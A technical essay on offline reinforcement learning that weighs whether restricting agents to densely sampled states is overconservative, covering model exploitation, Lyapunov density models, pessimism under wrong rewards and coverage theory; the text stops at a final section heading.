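# Overconservatism when agents are confined to densely sampled states

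## The restriction to familiar states and the objection to it

Offline reinforcement learning trains a decision-making system, or agent, using only a fixed record of past experience, such as a year of driving logs or a hospital's treatment histories. The method is most appealing where trial and error would hurt someone or break something. The usual safeguard is to restrict the agent to situations or actions that are common in the record. Critics object that this also rules out rare situations the agent would have handled well.

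In an invented example, a robot delivers parcels in a hilly town. Its state at any moment consists of its position, its speed, the slope of the ground, and whether the ground is wet. An action is a command to the wheels, and a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. For the first months, human operators steered the robot remotely. Their habits make up the behavior policy, which is whatever chose the actions in the recorded data. Engineers use the logs to train a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action. A planner then uses the world model as a simulator. It tries many sequences of actions, adds up the reward the model predicts for each, sends the first action of the best sequence to the wheels, and repeats the process from the robot's new state.

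Suppose the logs hold 100,000 moments, 20,000 of them in rain and 5,000 on ramps. If rain and ramps were independent, about 1,000 moments would involve both. But the operators disliked wet ramps and drove around them, so the logs contain only 12 such moments.

Data density is a measure of how often states like a given one, or pairs of a state and an action, occur in the training data. Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, give the standard formal version: a state-action pair counts as in-distribution if its probability density P(s, a) lies above a chosen level c. A familiar state, likewise, is one whose density lies above a threshold. With the threshold at one moment in a thousand, wet streets and dry ramps are both familiar to the robot, and a wet ramp, at roughly one in 8,000, is not. (Real sensor readings vary continuously, so engineers fit a statistical density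 model and do not count.)

Support is a looser notion that includes everything the data-collecting process can produce, however rarely, so it includes the wet ramp. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows how much this difference can matter with a one-dimensional corridor, where the behavior policy nearly always steps left but the agent must step right to reach the goal. An agent whose policy must stay close to the recorded frequencies misses the best route, while one that only has to choose actions within the support finds it. The example restricts actions, but the same distinction between "rare" and "impossible" applies to states.

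### Model exploitation

The main reason for the restriction is model exploitation, in which a planner chooses actions because the model wrongly predicts good results for them. Simply picking the option with the best prediction can cause this. Suppose a hundred routes to a customer all actually take ten minutes. The model's estimates are off by at most half a minute for familiar routes and by as much as four minutes for unfamiliar ones, in either direction. The planner picks the route with the lowest estimate. If more than a few routes are unfamiliar, the chosen route will almost certainly be one of them, with a predicted time of six or seven minutes, and the whole predicted saving will be error.

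The error then grows because each predicted state is the input to the next prediction. A small mistake at the first step means that the second step starts from a state the robot would never be in. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes how the search for better action sequences pushes a world model into regions that its training data rarely or never covered, where the errors are large and accumulate. An agent that learned by trial would drive the six-minute route, arrive after ten, and add the actual time to its data. An offline agent gets no such correction. Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, points out that optimizers find inputs for which a learned model wrongly predicts high returns or complete safety, and that those predictions stay wrong without new interaction.

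Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, show on video a policy exploiting errors in its world model. They trained a humanoid robot to grasp and lift a box entirely inside a world model learned from 16.5 hours of recorded play. The policy learned to move the hand into a lifting pose, which made the imagined box teleport into its grasp. In another imagined run, the hand stayed at a distance and the box slid toward it. To correct the model, they ran these policies on the physical robot, recorded the results, and retrained the model on them. They did this seven times, with 4.4 hours of new data. The final policy lifted the box in 8 of 10 real attempts. An agent that has only a fixed record cannot correct its model this way.

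*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) considers worlds with finitely many states and actions. It calls a model exploitable if there are two policies such that the first earns more in reality but the second earns more in the model. The paper proves that any sufficiently rich set of policies contains such a pair, unless the model ranks all policies correctly or rates them all equal. Considering only near-optimal policies does not prevent this. But the size of the reversals is limited when the planning horizon is short. Let δ be the model's largest error in transition probabilities over all state-action pairs, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let the reward at each step lie between 0 and 1. If the horizon is shorter than √(ε/δ) steps, no policy can beat another by more than ε in reality while losing to it by more than ε in the model. With ε = 1, an error of 0.01 allows about ten steps and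 an error of 0.0001 about a hundred.

Because δ is the worst error anywhere, one badly modeled corner of the town can make the guarantee useless for the whole town. If the agent stays out of that corner, both when planning and when acting, only the errors elsewhere count. This is the simplest argument for a restriction, though strictly it supports avoiding states with high error. Density serves as a proxy for error because nobody can measure a model's error directly where there are no data to compare it with.

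Researchers have blamed model exploitation for some failures that have another cause. Many offline methods train a policy on short imagined runs that begin at recorded states. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned model in such methods with the true dynamics, and performance collapsed in most environments. This happened because some states appear only at the last step of a run, so the algorithm relies on estimates of their value that it never corrects. Model exploitation could have produced the inflated values only if imagined rewards had been around 10⁸, but they stayed below 10. A better benchmark score after adding some form of caution is therefore weak evidence that the policy had been exploiting its model. The teleporting box is better evidence because the false physics is visible.

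### Limits on states, limits on actions, and uncertainty penalties

People use "staying close to the data" for rules that treat the wet ramp quite differently.

A limit on states controls where the agent may be. In *State-Constrained Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hepburn, Jin and Montana (2024) let the agent take unrecorded actions as long as they lead to a state in the data. The delivery robot could take a corner with a steering command that no operator ever used, if it ended up on a familiar stretch of pavement. Their rule requires only that a state appear in the record, so 12 moments on wet ramps would be enough to let the robot use them. A density threshold is stricter and keeps the robot off the ramps.

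A limit on actions restricts what the agent may do in its current state, and most published work concerns this type of limit. Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, sort these limits by strictness. A density constraint keeps the new policy statistically close to the behavior policy, a sample constraint allows only actions that the data contain for that state, and a support constraint allows any action that the behavior policy might have taken. Mao and colleagues judge density and sample constraints overly conservative in many scenarios. Recent planners still use similar constraints. *LePlanner* (2026) fits a density model to blocks of recorded actions and penalizes a planned block only when it is less likely than about 95% of the recorded ones. *Back on Track* (2026), a planner that corrects a robot during a task,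 draws candidate actions from a distribution centered on what the robot's existing policy would do.

An action limit can also keep the delivery robot off the wet ramp, but indirectly. The operators turned away at the foot of the ramp, so a policy held close to theirs does too. If the robot ends up on the ramp anyway, a state limit has already failed. An action limit still applies, but with only 12 moments to define normal driving there. Some methods limit both states and actions, including the Lyapunov density models of Kang and colleagues, which also consider whether the agent can stay in-distribution in the future.

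An uncertainty penalty is based on the model's estimate of its own error. Epistemic uncertainty is the part that more data would remove, and engineers often estimate it by training several models and measuring how much their predictions disagree, as the survey *World Models* (2026) explains. The planner then subtracts a multiple of that estimate from the reward. If all the models agree about the wet ramp, the penalty is small and the robot may use the ramp, however rare wet ramps are in the data. The objection to density thresholds therefore does not apply directly to uncertainty penalties, which are closer to what supporters of the objection want.

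### The objection in three premises

Against a rule that limits states by their density, the objection runs:

1. The rule forbids every state whose data density falls below the threshold.
2. The agent's model predicts some of those states accurately.
3. Some tasks require the agent to pass through states that are both rare and accurately predicted.

The rule therefore forbids behavior that would have been competent and safe, which is what overconservatism means here. The third premise must be about the same states as the second, because if the well-predicted rare states were all useless and the useful ones all badly predicted, the agent would lose nothing worthwhile by following the rule. A ban is also unnecessary when the model accurately predicts a bad outcome, such as the robot sliding backward down a ramp, because that prediction gives the planner enough reason to avoid it.

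The objection is several years old, though it has mostly been about actions and their value estimates. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* suggested in 2020 that excessive pessimism, meaning very low scores for options with little data, might be one of the bigger obstacles to better performance. In *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function*, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2022) asked "Are we being too conservative?" and proposed penalizing only the regions where a method's neural networks fail to generalize.

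The first premise looks true by definition, but it depends on what the density is measured over. *Compositional Conservatism* (Song, Lee and Kim, 2024) splits each state into an anchor state and a difference from it, and steers the agent's inputs toward cases in which both parts are familiar. If density is measured part by part, a wet ramp clears the threshold, because the data contain 20,000 moments of rain and 5,000 on a ramp. This defeats the premise, but only by adopting a different rule from the one being criticized. Replacing the ban with a penalty would also defeat it, since a lower score need not change the agent's choice. *Generalization in offline RL* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2026) proves that in certain symmetric problems a policy can generalize perfectly under arbitrarily heavy pessimism, if the pessimism respects the symmetry and the best action stays far enough ahead of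 the others. Uneven data, as in the wet ramp case, tend to break that condition.

**The second premise** depends on structure that the model could have learned from common states. On a dry ramp of ten degrees, the robot needs a friction coefficient of at least 0.18, the tangent of the slope, to stand without slipping. Suppose the model has learned from wet, level streets that rain cuts friction from 0.8 to 0.5. If slope and rain act separately, as they do in factored dynamics, the model has enough information to predict that the robot will hold on a wet ramp, even though it has hardly ever driven on one. *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (2023) calls a problem compositional when the test cases combine components seen in training in new ways. *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) calls such states "out-of-combination"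 and treats them as lying outside the support altogether, which is a harder case than the robot's 12 moments.

Refuting this premise would require showing that models predict rare recombinations no better than rare states in general. This could happen because of the physics. A painted steel ramp may grip well when dry and hardly at all when wet, and experience on level concrete would not reveal this. It could also happen because the trained network mixes up the effects of slope and rain, even if they act separately in the world.

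The third premise fails if there is nearly always a familiar detour that is about as good. With wet ramps banned, the robot may lose only a minute by going around by the road, but it can't deliver in the rain to a customer who lives at the top of the only ramp. Li and colleagues created the second situation in a simulated maze by deleting the data from two small areas on the critical paths to the goal. Three leading offline methods, all with limits on actions or cautious value estimates, failed badly. Since the experimenters placed the gaps where they would do the most harm, the result shows that a small gap can be ruinous, but not how often real tasks have one in such a place.

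### Telling well-predicted states from badly predicted ones

Even if all three premises hold, the defender of the restriction has a strong reply. The argument shows that good rare states exist, but an agent can use them only if it can identify them. Before the robot drives up a ramp, it has to know that the ramp is concrete, not steel, or at least that its prediction for this ramp is sound. If it can't know either, lifting the restriction allows it onto both kinds of ramp.

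According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, this requires a more accurate uncertainty estimate than exploration, in which an agent deliberately tries things it is unsure about. For exploration, the estimate only has to keep good behavior among the candidates, and including plenty of bad behavior does little harm. Offline, the estimate must show how far each prediction can be trusted. If the estimated uncertainty is too high, the agent is as timid as before, and if it is too low, the exploitation returns.

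The planner makes matters worse. If a check wrongly approves only 1% of badly predicted plans, it will approve about ten out of 1,000, and the planner will choose one of them if its predicted return is higher than that of every accurately predicted plan. An error rate measured on randomly drawn states is therefore a poor guide to the error rate on states that an optimizer selects. Learned models are also not normally well calibrated. Amigo and colleagues compared the spread of their models' predictions with the prediction error on 64 ordinary recorded runs, which were kept out of training and not picked by a planner. A ratio of one would mean that the spread matched the error. The ratio was 0.665 for their large model and 0.275 for the small one, which they describe as "confidently wrong".

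However, the reply does not show that density is the right test. Kang and colleagues concede that being in-distribution "does not necessarily guarantee" accuracy, and they defend the criterion as simple and widely used. The density model is also learned, so a planner can exploit its errors too. *Back on Track* reports that drawing candidates from near the data reduces exploitation of the world model without eliminating it. Both sides need a signal that tracks prediction error where data are sparse, but they disagree about whether any available signal does that better than density.

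## What staying in familiar states guarantees

A check on individual predictions covers one step at a time. A well-constructed density limit can keep an agent that starts among familiar states there for as long as it runs, though a plain density threshold doesn't achieve this. In 2022, Kang and colleagues addressed this gap with Lyapunov density models, which limit states and actions together and provide the fullest formal defense of confining agents to familiar states.

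### Dead ends

In a tiny version of the delivery robot's town, the robot starts at a junction between an alley and a road. The alley is too narrow to turn in. It ends in a yard, where the only possible move is a tight turn that takes the robot back to the junction. The road leads to a depot, where the robot can wait indefinitely. The operators often drove down the alley but nearly always stopped recording before the end, so the turn in the yard makes up only a thousandth of the data. (The last column, G, comes from the Lyapunov density model.)

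| State and action | Share of data, P | −log P | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction, enter the alley | 0.200 | 1.61 | 6.91 |
| Alley, drive on | 0.150 | 1.90 | 6.91 |
| Yard, turn around | 0.001 | 6.91 | 6.91 |
| Junction, take the road | 0.100 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Road, drive on | 0.100 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Depot, wait | 0.449 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Suppose the rule allows any state-action pair that makes up at least 5% of the data. Both moves at the junction meet this threshold, and the alley is the more common one. Two moves later the robot is in the yard, where its only move has a density one-fiftieth of the threshold, so it can no longer obey the rule.

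A planner that checked three moves ahead would detect the yard in time but fail again in a longer alley. Kang and colleagues show that the problem can arise at any planning horizon, even when the planner has the exact dynamics and data density. In their example, an agent starts at zero on a number line and earns reward for moving right. For a horizon of ten moves, the ten recorded moves to the right have a density of 1/22 each. At the tenth position the data spread over many different actions, say a hundred, so each has a density of only 1/2,200. The planner finds ten permitted moves and takes the first. From there to the tenth position, the data contain only moves to the right. The individual actions at the tenth position are rare, but the position is no rarer than the nine before it, so a limit on states alone would not flag it.

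### A guarantee for the whole trajectory

In control theory, a Lyapunov function assigns each state a number, often pictured as energy, that a controller can always keep from rising. A Lyapunov density model does the same with rarity in the data. Write f(s, a) for the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s. A continuous function G is a Lyapunov density model if it meets two conditions:

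1. For every pair (s, a), there is a next action a′ such that G(f(s, a), a′) ≤ G(s, a).
2. For every pair (s, a), G(s, a) ≥ −log P(s, a).

The first condition means that the agent always has a next action that does not increase G. The second means that G never underestimates how rare a pair is, since −log P is large where data are rare.

The proof of the main theorem uses the set of all pairs with G ≤ −log c. If the agent's current pair is in this set, the first condition guarantees a next action whose pair is also in the set, and the same argument applies at every later step. By the second condition, every pair in the set has a density of at least c. An agent inside the set can therefore stay at or above the density threshold forever, provided that it keeps choosing actions that the set allows.

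Many functions meet the two conditions. The one that forbids least is

G(s₀, a₀) = min over a₁, a₂, … of [ max over t ≥ 0 of −log P(s_t, a_t) ].

A future's score is the rarity of its rarest moment, and a choice's value is the lowest score among the possible futures that begin with it. Every future that begins with the alley includes the turn in the yard, so the alley's value is 6.91. The road has a future whose rarity never exceeds 2.30. A 5% threshold corresponds to −log 0.05, or 3.00, so only the road passes.

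An algorithm can find these values without listing every possible future. It starts with −log P for each pair, then repeatedly replaces each value with the larger of the pair's own −log P and the lowest current value among the actions available next. The yard's 6.91 reaches the second alley move on the first pass and the decision at the junction on the second pass.

The plain threshold forbids only the turn in the yard, but the Lyapunov rule also forbids both alley moves, which together make up 35% of the data. If the robot's model predicts the turn accurately, all three bans are unnecessary. So when a rule guards against dead ends, mistakenly banning one rare state also bans every familiar state that leads only there.

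The size of the region left to the agent depends on how the data were collected. Kang and colleagues computed G for a simple system that spirals outward from its center unless something steadies it. When the recorded actions were random and centered on zero, the region where an agent could maintain a high density became very small. When the data came from a noisy controller that steadied the system, the region kept most of the volume of the dense data. The theorem holds in both cases, but it is much more useful when the recorded behavior already includes ways of staying in familiar states.

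In practice, engineers have to learn both the density and G from data, and errors in either weaken the guarantee. Familiarity also doesn't by itself guarantee accuracy, so Kang and colleagues assume that the error in predicted reward at any pair is at most some constant divided by √P. The upper limit on error is then almost three times as high for a pair eight times as rare. The actual error on a rare pair may be far lower, as it would be on the wet ramp if slope and rain act separately. Their analysis therefore supports trusting predictions where data are dense, but it doesn't show that predictions are bad where data are sparse, which is the claim the objection disputes.

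Later methods change parts of this scheme. *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (2026) uses a Lyapunov density model to filter imagined trajectories and adapts the agent after training. Its version of the first condition averages over possible next states, which allows for random dynamics, but a single transition can still violate the condition. *Data driven synthesis of provable invariant sets via stochastically sampled data* (2025) takes a related approach from control theory that needs no density. It uses pairs of successive states, the limits on where the system may go, and a bound on how sharply the next state can change when the current one does. If that bound is 2, a state one centimeter from a recorded one must lead to a state within two centimeters of the recorded next state, however few visits the data contain. The method does need samples from across the region, and its user must know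 the bound.

### The hopper that stood still

Kang and colleagues tested their limit on three simulated control tasks: moving a one-legged hopper to a given position, landing a lunar lander on a given pad, and controlling insulin to hold a virtual patient's blood glucose near a target. The datasets contained about 8.5 million transitions for the hopper, 1.65 million for the lander and 1 million for the patient. Trained experts generated the hopper and lander data, with random noise added to their actions to widen coverage.

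In each of three tasks, a planner used a learned dynamics model with a Lyapunov density limit, a plain density threshold, a limit on disagreement among five models, or no limit. Without a limit it rarely succeeded. The density threshold and the disagreement limit both helped, but the Lyapunov limit gave the best results on all three tasks. The comparison may overstate its advantage, because the planner looked only one step ahead and a plain threshold therefore could not detect dead ends. The main scores also use the best threshold for each method, which the experimenters found by running the agent in the simulator, whereas an engineer with only a fixed dataset would have to guess it.

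A wrong guess at the threshold can make the agent fail, as it did with the hopper. With a loose threshold, the hopper fell over, much as it did with no limit, because the planner was still exploiting the model's errors. With a threshold near the middle of the range, it hopped to its goal. With the tightest threshold, it stayed upright and in-distribution but stood still and never reached the goal. The backup policy probably explains why it stood still. When none of the planner's candidate actions passed the limit, the agent switched to a policy that seeks out the densest data it can reach, and at the tightest setting hardly any candidates can have passed.

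The tight limit was clearly overconservative, since the hopper reached its goal without falling at the middle setting. However, the objection concerns odd combinations of familiar parts, which the tight limit did not cut off here; the data contained plenty of ordinary hopping. A defender of the restriction would also point out that a better threshold solved the problem. The objection is strongest where no threshold can work because the useful rare states are as rare as the dangerous ones. For example, a wet concrete ramp and a wet steel one could easily be equally rare in the data.

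The fall rate is also only a rough measure of how often the agent left the data. Kang and colleagues used it because nothing had gone wrong in nearly all the recorded states. For the hopper and the lander, they assigned a very low density by hand to the points where recorded runs had ended early. The limit therefore contained some direct information about failure, which may account for part of the safety.

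### Good behavior from wrong rewards

Besides guarding against prediction errors, the restriction can help agents learn good policies from wrong reward labels. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the reward labels in recorded data with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. Offline algorithms often still learned good policies, and some of these did better than policies trained on the true rewards.

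Suppose that rewards lie between −1 and 1 and that each step counts for 1% less than the one before. Even if every recorded step earns −1, an agent that stays within the data forever loses only 100. If a pessimistic algorithm assumes that leaving the data loses more than 100, the best policy under that assumption is to stay inside, whatever the reward labels are. The value updates carry the assumed loss back from the edge of the data to earlier decisions, much as the Lyapunov update carries the yard's rarity back to the junction. The agent therefore also avoids dead ends, which simply copying recorded actions does not ensure.

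Li, Misra and colleagues call this a survival instinct and formalize it in their Proposition 1. Under some regularity conditions, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm learns a policy that comes close to solving the problem of maximizing the labeled reward without leaving the support of the data. The more pessimistic the algorithm, the closer it comes. The constraint depends only on whether a state-action pair occurs in the data, so in principle 12 recorded moments on wet ramps are as good as 5,000. With finite data, however, pessimism can act more like a soft density limit. One algorithm in the study subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/√n for a pair that occurs n times, so a pair recorded 12 times gets about 20 times the penalty of one recorded 5,000 times.

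Keeping an agent within the data helps only if doing so leads to good behavior. In a small grid world, an agent had to reach a key and avoid lava. Recordings in the data ended early if the agent touched the lava, but an agent that reached the key could stay there forever. A pessimistic agent, which stayed within the data, reached the key with all three kinds of wrong label, but an agent that copied the data failed.

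The larger experiments, with about 16,000 trained agents, show how much this depends on the data. The table gives ATAC's scores on simulated robots from D4RL, a standard set of offline benchmarks. ATAC is one of the algorithms with provable pessimism. A score of 100 is roughly expert level.

| Training data | Recorded behavior | True rewards | All zeros | Random | Sign flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
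| Hopper, one mediocre policy | 44.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, many policies from training | 15.0 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Half-cheetah, mediocre and expert mixed | 64.4 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

In the first row, recordings ended when the hopper fell, so longer recordings were also better. The recorded hopper lasted 457 steps on average, while the hopper trained with any of the three wrong reward labels stayed up for more than 997 of a possible 1,000. In the second row, the data came from many different policies, and the agent could stay within the support in several ways, not all of them good. The half-cheetah is a two-legged runner whose episodes always last 1,000 steps, so survival gives the agent no information about how to run well. With wrong reward labels, it did worse than the average of its data.

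Even the first row needs qualification. For the wrong-reward runs, Li, Misra and colleagues deleted the transitions in which the hopper fell, so that falling would lie outside the data. With the same deletion and the true rewards, ATAC scored 88.1, so the wrong rewards improved the score by less than the table suggests. The researchers also chose the strength of the pessimism by checking true scores in trial runs, so the correct rewards had some influence on agents supposedly trained without them. Not every cautious algorithm is equally robust to wrong rewards. The score of conservative Q-learning (CQL), a popular method that lowers its value estimates for unrecorded actions, fell from 81.4 to 2.0 on a walking robot when zeros replaced the rewards.

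On manipulation tasks the effect can be large. After ATAC trained on sign-flipped rewards, a simulated arm inserted a peg in 92% of attempts with new goals, compared with 58% for simple copying. But the experimenters had changed the recordings so that reaching the goal ended an episode, which ATAC treats as surviving forever. In the original benchmark, successes and failures all last 500 steps, so the data would generally have lacked that advantage.

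Li, Misra and colleagues also conclude that if the data cover only safe states, and some safe policy stays within them, a pessimistic agent will very probably visit only safe states. To test this, they took 16 datasets from a safety benchmark, removed every transition that had incurred a safety cost, and trained ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. One of these, ATAC, stayed within the cost limit on 9 of the 16 tasks. The best specialized algorithm for each task, which had the full data and knew the limit, did so on 7. But on the four tasks that involved driving in circles, ATAC's costs were between 2.8 and 6 times the limit. The specialized algorithms also did poorly on those tasks, though less so. The theorem requires that some safe policy can stay within the remaining data, and deleting the unsafe transitions does not ensure this.

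These results add a condition to the objection. Correctly predicting a bad outcome makes a ban unnecessary only if the reward counts that outcome as bad. Suppose the operators stayed off wet ramps because pedestrians tend to slip there, and nobody put this into the reward. The robot could predict its own motion perfectly and still knock someone over. A policy that stays close to the record would avoid the ramps without representing why the operators did.

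This protection is only as good as the operators' recorded habits, though. They may have avoided wet ramps out of concern for pedestrians, or only because their shifts rarely fell on rainy days, and the data would have the same gap either way. If they had often driven on the sidewalk, staying close to the data would preserve that habit too. Li, Misra and colleagues warn that a bias in the data can conflict with what the user wants, and that even the correct reward may then fail to produce the right behavior. Their theory constrains only support, so it gives no reason to prefer a high density threshold to a limit on support.

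### Returning from unfamiliar states

Any such guarantee assumes that the agent begins inside the permitted set and that nothing pushes it out. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists the ways an agent can leave the set: the policy may take an action that the data do not support, the environment may be random, or an outside disturbance such as wind may move the robot. Standard offline training updates the policy only at recorded states, so its behavior elsewhere is more or less arbitrary, and one mistake tends to lead to another.

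State-correction methods train the agent to return to familiar states. In *Recovering from Out-of-sample States via Inverse Dynamics in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Yao and Tan (2023) add a little noise to each recorded state but keep the recorded next state as the destination. An inverse dynamics model predicts the action that leads from the noisy state to that destination, and the policy learns to imitate it. In one test, 20 steps of random actions knocked a simulated hopper off course. The method's score fell by 6.2%, compared with 51.0% for CQL.

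Some familiar states are not worth returning to, particularly if much of the data shows poor behavior. SCAS, a method from Mao, Wang and colleagues, gives more weight to recorded next states with a high estimated value. Its total score across 12 locomotion datasets was 810.1, compared with 708.9 for CQL. The method of Jiang and colleagues scored 606.7 in the same comparison, although they had reported it ahead of CQL in their own tests. Returning to familiar states in general is thus less certain to help than returning to good ones.

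More recent work tests larger departures from the training data. *RAD* (2025) retrieves target states from the dataset and guides the agent toward them. In one experiment, the agent had to start in a corner of a maze that the data left out. RAD performed better than the methods it was compared with, which suggests that an agent can sometimes act sensibly in a region it has no data for, at least for long enough to get out.

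None of this does much about overconservatism, because the agent is still supposed to stay in the familiar region. If someone pushed the delivery robot onto a wet ramp, a state-correction method would bring it back down, even if the customer were waiting at the top. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) moves further from that assumption with DOSER, a method that detects unfamiliar states and actions by how badly a generative model reconstructs them. DOSER then uses a learned dynamics model to sort the unfamiliar actions into harmful ones, which it suppresses, and promising ones, which earn a bonus. The sorting can be no better than the dynamics model's predictions where data are scarce.

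## Why scarce data need not mean poor prediction

A model can predict well where it has hardly any data if what it learned elsewhere carries over. That depends on both the kind of model and the data. For example, a straight line fitted to measurements with a gap in the middle can predict well inside the gap if the relationship is linear there too, but may predict poorly if it isn't.

### A line across a gap

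Suppose we take 50 measurements at x = 0, 50 at x = 10, and none in between, and each is the true value plus independent noise with variance σ². The least-squares line passes through the average of the measurements at each end, and each average has variance σ²/50 = 0.02σ². At x = 5, where there are no data, the line's height is the mean of the two averages, so its variance is (0.02σ² + 0.02σ²)/4 = 0.01σ², the lowest anywhere on the line.

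In general, as lecture notes from Duke University derive, the variance of the fitted value at x is

σ² × [1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²],

where n is the number of measurements and x̄ is their average position. Nothing in the formula counts the measurements near x. What matters is how far x lies from the middle of the data, relative to how widely the data spread. At x = 15, beyond the data, the variance is 0.05σ². A density threshold would allow both ends and forbid x = 5, where the line does best.

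Now suppose the true curve follows the line everywhere except for a bump between x = 4 and x = 6, where it rises to 3σ above the line. The 100 measurements stay the same, so the fitted line and its calculated precision do too. The standard error at x = 5 is still 0.1σ, but the prediction there is off by 3σ, or thirty standard errors, and no data point reveals it. Training several models and measuring their disagreement would not help if they were all straight lines, because they would nearly coincide at x = 5 and all miss the bump.

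King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, describe the same problem in political science. With American data, an analyst can sensibly estimate how a two-point rise in inflation would affect a president's approval. The same model will also produce an estimate and a confidence interval for a 200-point rise. The interval is correct if the model is, but analysts assume the model's form holds everywhere and can check it only near the data.

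They also prove that if two models agree at the data and their slopes never exceed L₁ and L₂, their predictions at a distance D from the data differ by at most (L₁ + L₂) × D. In the example, x = 5 is five units from the nearest data, so two curves with slopes of up to 1 could match at both ends and still differ by 10 in the middle. The bound gives some support for keeping an agent close to sampled states, but not for requiring those states to be densely sampled. One accurate measurement at x = 5 would reduce D to zero there, while another thousand at x = 0 would leave it unchanged. The bound is also only a maximum, and the true curve may be as smooth as the line.

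### Coverage measured in features

Features are the quantities that a model computes from its input and combines using learned weights. A straight line has two features, the constant 1 and x. *A Tutorial* (2025) defines feature coverage as having data whose features span every direction in the feature space. In ordinary prediction problems, this is enough to learn from a manageable number of samples if the model can represent the true function. Data at two different values of x are enough to fit a line, but a parabola needs three because it has a third feature, x². With data only at x = 0 and x = 10, infinitely many parabolas fit equally well and disagree at x = 5.

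Theorists of offline reinforcement learning have more often measured coverage with a density ratio. Let ρ(s, a) be the share of the data at a state-action pair, and d(s, a) the share of its time that some good policy would spend there. The density ratio is the largest value of d/ρ over all pairs, and it is infinite if the policy ever visits a pair that is absent from the data. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still defines coverage this way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a theorem of Rashidinejad and colleagues about tabular problems, in which the agent learns about each state separately. If the ratio for the best policy is infinite in such a problem, no algorithm can guarantee a better result than the behavior policy. This does not refute the objection, because the theorem assumes that what the agent learns on wet streets and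 dry ramps cannot help it predict what will happen on a wet ramp.

Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, drop that assumption. Their algorithm limits neither states nor actions directly. It is pessimistic about models, and works in three steps:

1. From a set M of candidate world models, find the one that fits the data best.
2. Keep every candidate whose predictions on the recorded state-action pairs are close to those of the best one.
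3. Score each policy by its value in whichever surviving model is worst for it, and choose the policy with the highest score.

If the true model is among the survivors, no policy's score can exceed its true value. The chosen policy π̂ scores at least as high as any rival π*, so it can fall short of π* only by as much as the algorithm underrates π*. Errors about all the other policies drop out. This is why the data need to cover only one good policy, a condition called partial coverage. With n recorded transitions, Uehara and Sun prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

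V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ c₁ (1 − γ)⁻² √(C† ln(c₂|M|/δ) / n).

Here V is a policy's true value, γ is the discount factor, |M| is the number of candidate models, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. C† measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, across candidate models, of a model's average squared error in the places π* would visit to its average squared error on the data. A high C† means that some model could fit the data well but be badly wrong in the places π* would visit. C† is never higher than the density ratio, and in tabular problems the two are equal.

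When the model's predictions are weighted sums of features φ(s, a), a simpler quantity can replace C†. The relative condition number is

max over w of [average of (w·φ)² under the policy] / [average of (w·φ)² under the data].

Think of w as a possible mistake in the learned weights. The numerator is then the squared prediction error this mistake causes along the policy's route, and the denominator is the squared error it causes in the data. Uehara and Sun note that this number also never exceeds the density ratio and can be finite when the density ratio is infinite. The table shows this for the earlier example, with each x as a state and a policy that stays at one x.

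| x | Share of data | Density ratio | Relative condition number, line | Relative condition number, parabola |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | none | infinite | 1 | infinite |
| 10 | 50% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | none | infinite | 5 | infinite |

Dividing the numbers for the line by 100, the number of measurements, gives back the variances of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.05.

Only 12 of the delivery robot's 100,000 recorded moments were on wet ramps, so a policy that spent all its time there would have a density ratio of about 8,300. If the model predicts wheel slip as a baseline plus one fixed amount for rain and another for a ramp, the relative condition number is only about 26. The prediction is then as precise as the average of 3,800 direct measurements on wet ramps. But if the model also includes an extra amount for rain and a ramp together, the relative condition number rises to about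 8,300, because only those 12 moments contain any information about the extra amount.

Engineers can compute a similar number for a single input from the recorded data alone. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists ridge leverage scores and density-ratio estimates as practical checks on coverage. Ridge leverage scores are closely related to the numbers for the line.

Several obstacles make these theorems hard to apply to a working robot. Uehara and Sun say that their search over policies and surviving models is not computationally efficient. They also propose a version that samples a new model from a probability distribution over the candidates before each policy update, but its guarantee holds only on average over a prior distribution of possible worlds. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) proves that the coverage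 number for such an average is never higher than the worst-case number.

The usual density ratio partly matters again when the agent has to learn the features, as neural networks do. Uehara and Sun's guarantee for that case also requires a limit on how much more often the new policy takes any action, in a given state, than the behavior policy did. The guarantee would not hold if the new policy used a steering command that the operators never used.

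The favorable results also mostly concern models of the dynamics. Many offline methods instead learn a value function, which estimates the total future reward from each state. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (2020) proves that the amount of data these methods need can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even with good feature coverage and a true value function that is a weighted sum of the features. Least squares, for example, works backward from the last step and uses each fitted value as the target for the step before, so errors can multiply. The failure of value estimates in sparse regions is therefore weak evidence that one-step predictions fail there.

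### How the choice of coordinates changes density

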